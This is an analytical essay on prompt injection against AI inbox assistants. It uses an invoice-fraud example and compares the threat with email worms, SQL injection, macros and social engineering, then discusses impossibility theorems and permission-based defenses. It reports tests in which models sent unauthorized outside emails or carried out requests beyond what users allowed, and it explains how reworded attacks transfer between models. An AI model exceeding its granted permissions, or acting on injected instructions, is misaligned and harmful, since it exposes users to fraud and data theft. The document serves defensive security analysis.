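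Two other tests involved no deliberate attack. In one, the user allowed the assistant to do a certain kind of task, and the assistant then received a request outside that permission. Three models carried out 30% to 36% of these requests. After the assistant had received between one and ten legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

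In the other test, a colleague asked in one message for an authorized internal task and an unauthorized email to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

A clear rule from the user helps considerably, even though the model still has to apply it. For example, a user could tell the assistant never to send invoices to a new address without asking. Judging a request by past ones is riskier, since an attacker could send several harmless requests first to make a later one seem normal.

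### What the impossibility arguments prove

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a formal version of their impossibility argument. It compares two situations in which the assistant has exactly the same information but the same action is right in one and wrong in the other. If the assistant acts with probability *p* in the first situation, it must also act with probability *p* in the second. Its two error rates are then

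P(acts when it should not) + P(refuses when it should act) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

If an assistant can't distinguish attackers' requests to forward invoices from legitimate ones, forwarding 90% of the invoices means fulfilling 90% of the attackers' requests and refusing 10% of the legitimate ones. Forwarding only 10% swaps the two rates. They always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

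The proof is sound, but it applies only if such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it does not show that one exists for every assistant. If the software can check the manager's approval in a company system, the two situations no longer look the same, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Asking Priya could have the same effect if she knows the answer or can find out.

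Suppose the company receives 1,000 legitimate requests for invoices and five fraudulent ones. If the assistant can use a list of known auditors' addresses to confirm 980 of the legitimate requests and identify four of the fraudulent ones, a person has to check only 21. The assistant can handle the other 984 without solving the general problem of telling legitimate requests from fraudulent ones.

The theorem also applies to people. A human clerk with the same two emails and no way to check would face the same choice between errors. The theorem describes a limit on acting without enough information, not a weakness specific to language models. The paper's title, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, is fair for an agent that has to act on claims it can't check, but it doesn't mean that every assistant will always be open to theft.

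#### An argument about the model itself

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) require that a model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory stay the same when someone rewrites outside text without changing its meaning. They argue that no mechanism inside a model that processes trusted and untrusted text together can guarantee this.

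Part of the argument concerns how well anything can tell the two kinds of text apart from the model's internal numbers. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

*P*ₑ = ½(1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of the two sets of numbers differ. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.98, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 1% of the time.

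Overlap is easy to show for single words, because a model starts with the same numbers for "send" whoever wrote it. The surrounding text changes those numbers in later stages of processing, where Pant and colleagues assume some overlap without proving it. Their conclusion also concerns only a perfect guarantee, so it would hold whether attacks succeeded once in ten attempts or once in a billion.

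Their theorem excludes systems in which separate software decides whether a tool call may go ahead, so it doesn't apply to CaMeL's policy checks. Those checks would not solve the invoice problem by themselves, because even a system that perfectly separates instructions from data still has to find out whether the manager approved the request. The two arguments concern separate problems, and neither rules out useful limits on what an assistant can do.

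### Chance and rewording

Melissa's code followed the same steps every time it started on a suitable computer, but a model may follow an injected instruction on one run and not on the next. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 attack email that succeeded against ChatGPT in 50% of tests with a particular user request.

The success rate varies with the text. Ye and colleagues measured how strongly a model mistook outside text for the user's words, then made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when this confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

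Chance affected email worms too, since a recipient might not open the attachment or might have the wrong software. But engineers could find a computer on which the worm worked, install a patch and check that it no longer did. One successful test of a model says much less. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent tests, its true success rate *p* could still be as high as the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

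at the usual 95% confidence level. For large *n*, *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 failures in a row, the success rate could still be about 1%, and an attacker who reached 10,000 assistants would then succeed about 100 times.

Unreliability is also a problem for the attacker. An attack with four steps, each 70% likely to work, succeeds only about 24% of the time. David C points out that attackers will probably need repeated attempts to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can give defenders an early warning. A company can use that warning only if it records the calls and someone reviews them.

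Attackers can easily retry a prompt injection by rewording it. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. People also edited Melissa and ILOVEYOU, but they needed some programming knowledge, and a mistake could stop the code from working. A language model can produce hundreds of readable versions of an email within minutes.

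Many of those versions will fail. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues rephrased every attack in a set while keeping its argument the same, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. But an attacker can test versions privately and send only the best. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that emails refined against Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked unchanged on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

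An attacker in 2000 could likewise expect one script to run on any computer with Windows Script Host. But engineers then knew which component ran the script and could turn that component off.

### The argument over which comparison fits

Security researchers disagree about which older problem prompt injection most resembles. The answer matters because each comparison suggests a different remedy.

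#### SQL injection

Prompt injection got its name from SQL injection, but David C calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that developers will find an equivalent of parameterised queries. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that developers can reduce but not remove the risk of someone misleading it. He writes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

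He still draws a lesson from the history of SQL injection. Websites adopted databases before most developers had dealt with the danger, and attacks peaked around 2010. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. He fears the same will happen as companies add language models to most of their software. The comparison is therefore more useful as a warning about careless adoption than as a guide to a technical fix.

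#### Malware

Brodt and colleagues classify these attacks as malware and call them "promptware". They define promptware as a text, image or recording that manipulates a model into malicious activity using an application's permissions and functions. They consider it closer to script injection than to SQL injection, because the damage can extend well beyond a database. A conventional attack on a memory error in AI software isn't promptware, since no prompt starts it.

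One framework divides an attack into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and action on the objective. Melissa fits this framework quite well. It arrived in a document, lowered Word's security setting, read the address book, copied itself into Normal.dot and mailed itself to new victims. It also leaked documents, though by accident. It had no command-and-control stage, in which an attacker sends new orders to a compromised machine.

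Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 studies and incidents by the number of stages involved.

| Period | Cases | Cases with four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |

The increase shows that researchers have demonstrated more elaborate attacks as assistants gained more functions. It doesn't measure crime, because many of the cases are demonstrations and the cases were chosen for their prominence. None of the attacks had all seven stages, and only two used prompts for command and control.

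The classification is useful because it draws attention to what happens after the model reads the instruction. In a February 2026 essay, Brodt and colleagues advise developers to assume that an attacker will get in and to block the later stages. Earlier email defenses also blocked later stages when they limited access to the address book or stopped outgoing mail.

The same essay exaggerates how new the problem is. It contrasts language models with traditional systems that "strictly separate executable code from user data". Word did not separate them in 1995, when a document could contain both a letter and a macro. The malware label also fits a prompt that copies itself better than an email that merely states a false account number, which works by deception, like an ordinary scam.

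#### Macros and Windows 95

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has compared prompt injection with Office macros. In both cases, attackers abuse a function of everyday software that the vendor can't simply remove, because customers want it. The comparison is weaker on detection, since Office can find every macro in a document it can read, but nobody can list every sentence that a model might treat as an instruction.

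In Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, Steve Newman argues that Windows 95 was both flexible and insecure because any program could change almost anything on the computer. Closing off that access would have broken thousands of programs, so Microsoft spent years moving users to systems based on Windows NT, which became mainstream with Windows XP. Newman expects AI agents to have similar trouble because they are also meant to do almost anything.

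He recognizes that the comparison has an important limit, because engineers in 1995 already knew how to design a secure operating system and the difficulty was moving everyone to one. He writes that nobody knows how to make a general AI agent secure by design, and that the known methods either severely restrict its uses or only make attacks harder.

Windows XP came out in 2001, but infected mail became far more common over the next three years. An email worm didn't need control of the whole computer, because an ordinary user's rights were enough to read addresses and send mail. Similarly, a secure operating system would do little to stop an inbox assistant from misusing access that the user had given it.

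#### Deceiving a person

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a form of social engineering aimed at conversational AI. Social engineering means tricking people into giving up information or doing something for the attacker. In March 2026, OpenAI argued that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, and that detecting such an attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

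OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Customers sometimes lie, so the employer sets refund limits that apply even when a lie succeeds. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

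This is the best comparison for the two invoice emails. Tom's false message could deceive Priya as easily as her assistant, and for the same reason. The comparison also explains why a company would limit even a trusted employee's powers.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", as Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading. It does warrant caution, because an assistant can follow instructions in white text that a person wouldn't see. An attacker can also practice on a model and then use the same email on thousands of assistants that run it, whereas a scammer has no exact copy of the target to practice on.

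In a reply to a reader on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier asked whether AI assistants make the same kinds of mistakes as human assistants. He noted that people have millennia of experience with human mistakes and very little with those of AI. Office procedures rely on that experience. For example, a company may require two people to approve a payment because it is unlikely that both will fall for the same trick, but two copies of one model might well do so.

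OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but it still recommends giving an AI agent the controls that a human in the same job would need.

### Limits that ignore the wording

The email precedent is still useful despite the five differences. Macros were useful content too, and nobody could have banned them altogether. Office was never able to distinguish good macros from bad ones. The most effective defenses restricted what code could do, or where it could come from, without judging its purpose. An assistant's software can do the same by checking each action against rules that the message can't change.

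In the invoice example, the finance department could keep a list of auditors' addresses that neither the assistant nor outsiders can edit. Before an invoice goes out, ordinary code would check the recipient against that list. In April, the attacker's address wouldn't be on it, so the code would block the invoice. Because the code checks only the recipient's address, the result wouldn't depend on how the attacker worded the email or how well the model spots fraud.

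David C passes on a more general rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Tom can't send others invoices from Priya's files, so an assistant reading an email from him couldn't either. The rule would stop the April theft even without a list of auditors, but it would also delay the legitimate March request until Priya approved it.

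*ContextLure* recommends checking every action with outside effects against a separately maintained record of permissions, but does not present this as a defense proven in a commercial product. Someone would also have to keep the record up to date, since the assistant couldn't email a new auditor who was missing from it. The check would offer no protection if the record let the assistant send to any address.

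Microsoft could strictly limit macros from the internet with little disruption because most people rarely needed them. Inbox assistants routinely forward documents, so similarly strict limits on forwarding would interrupt users more often.

Such limits also can't correct a false summary. If Priya asks about the April email, the assistant may report the claimed approval as fact, and she might then forward the invoice herself.
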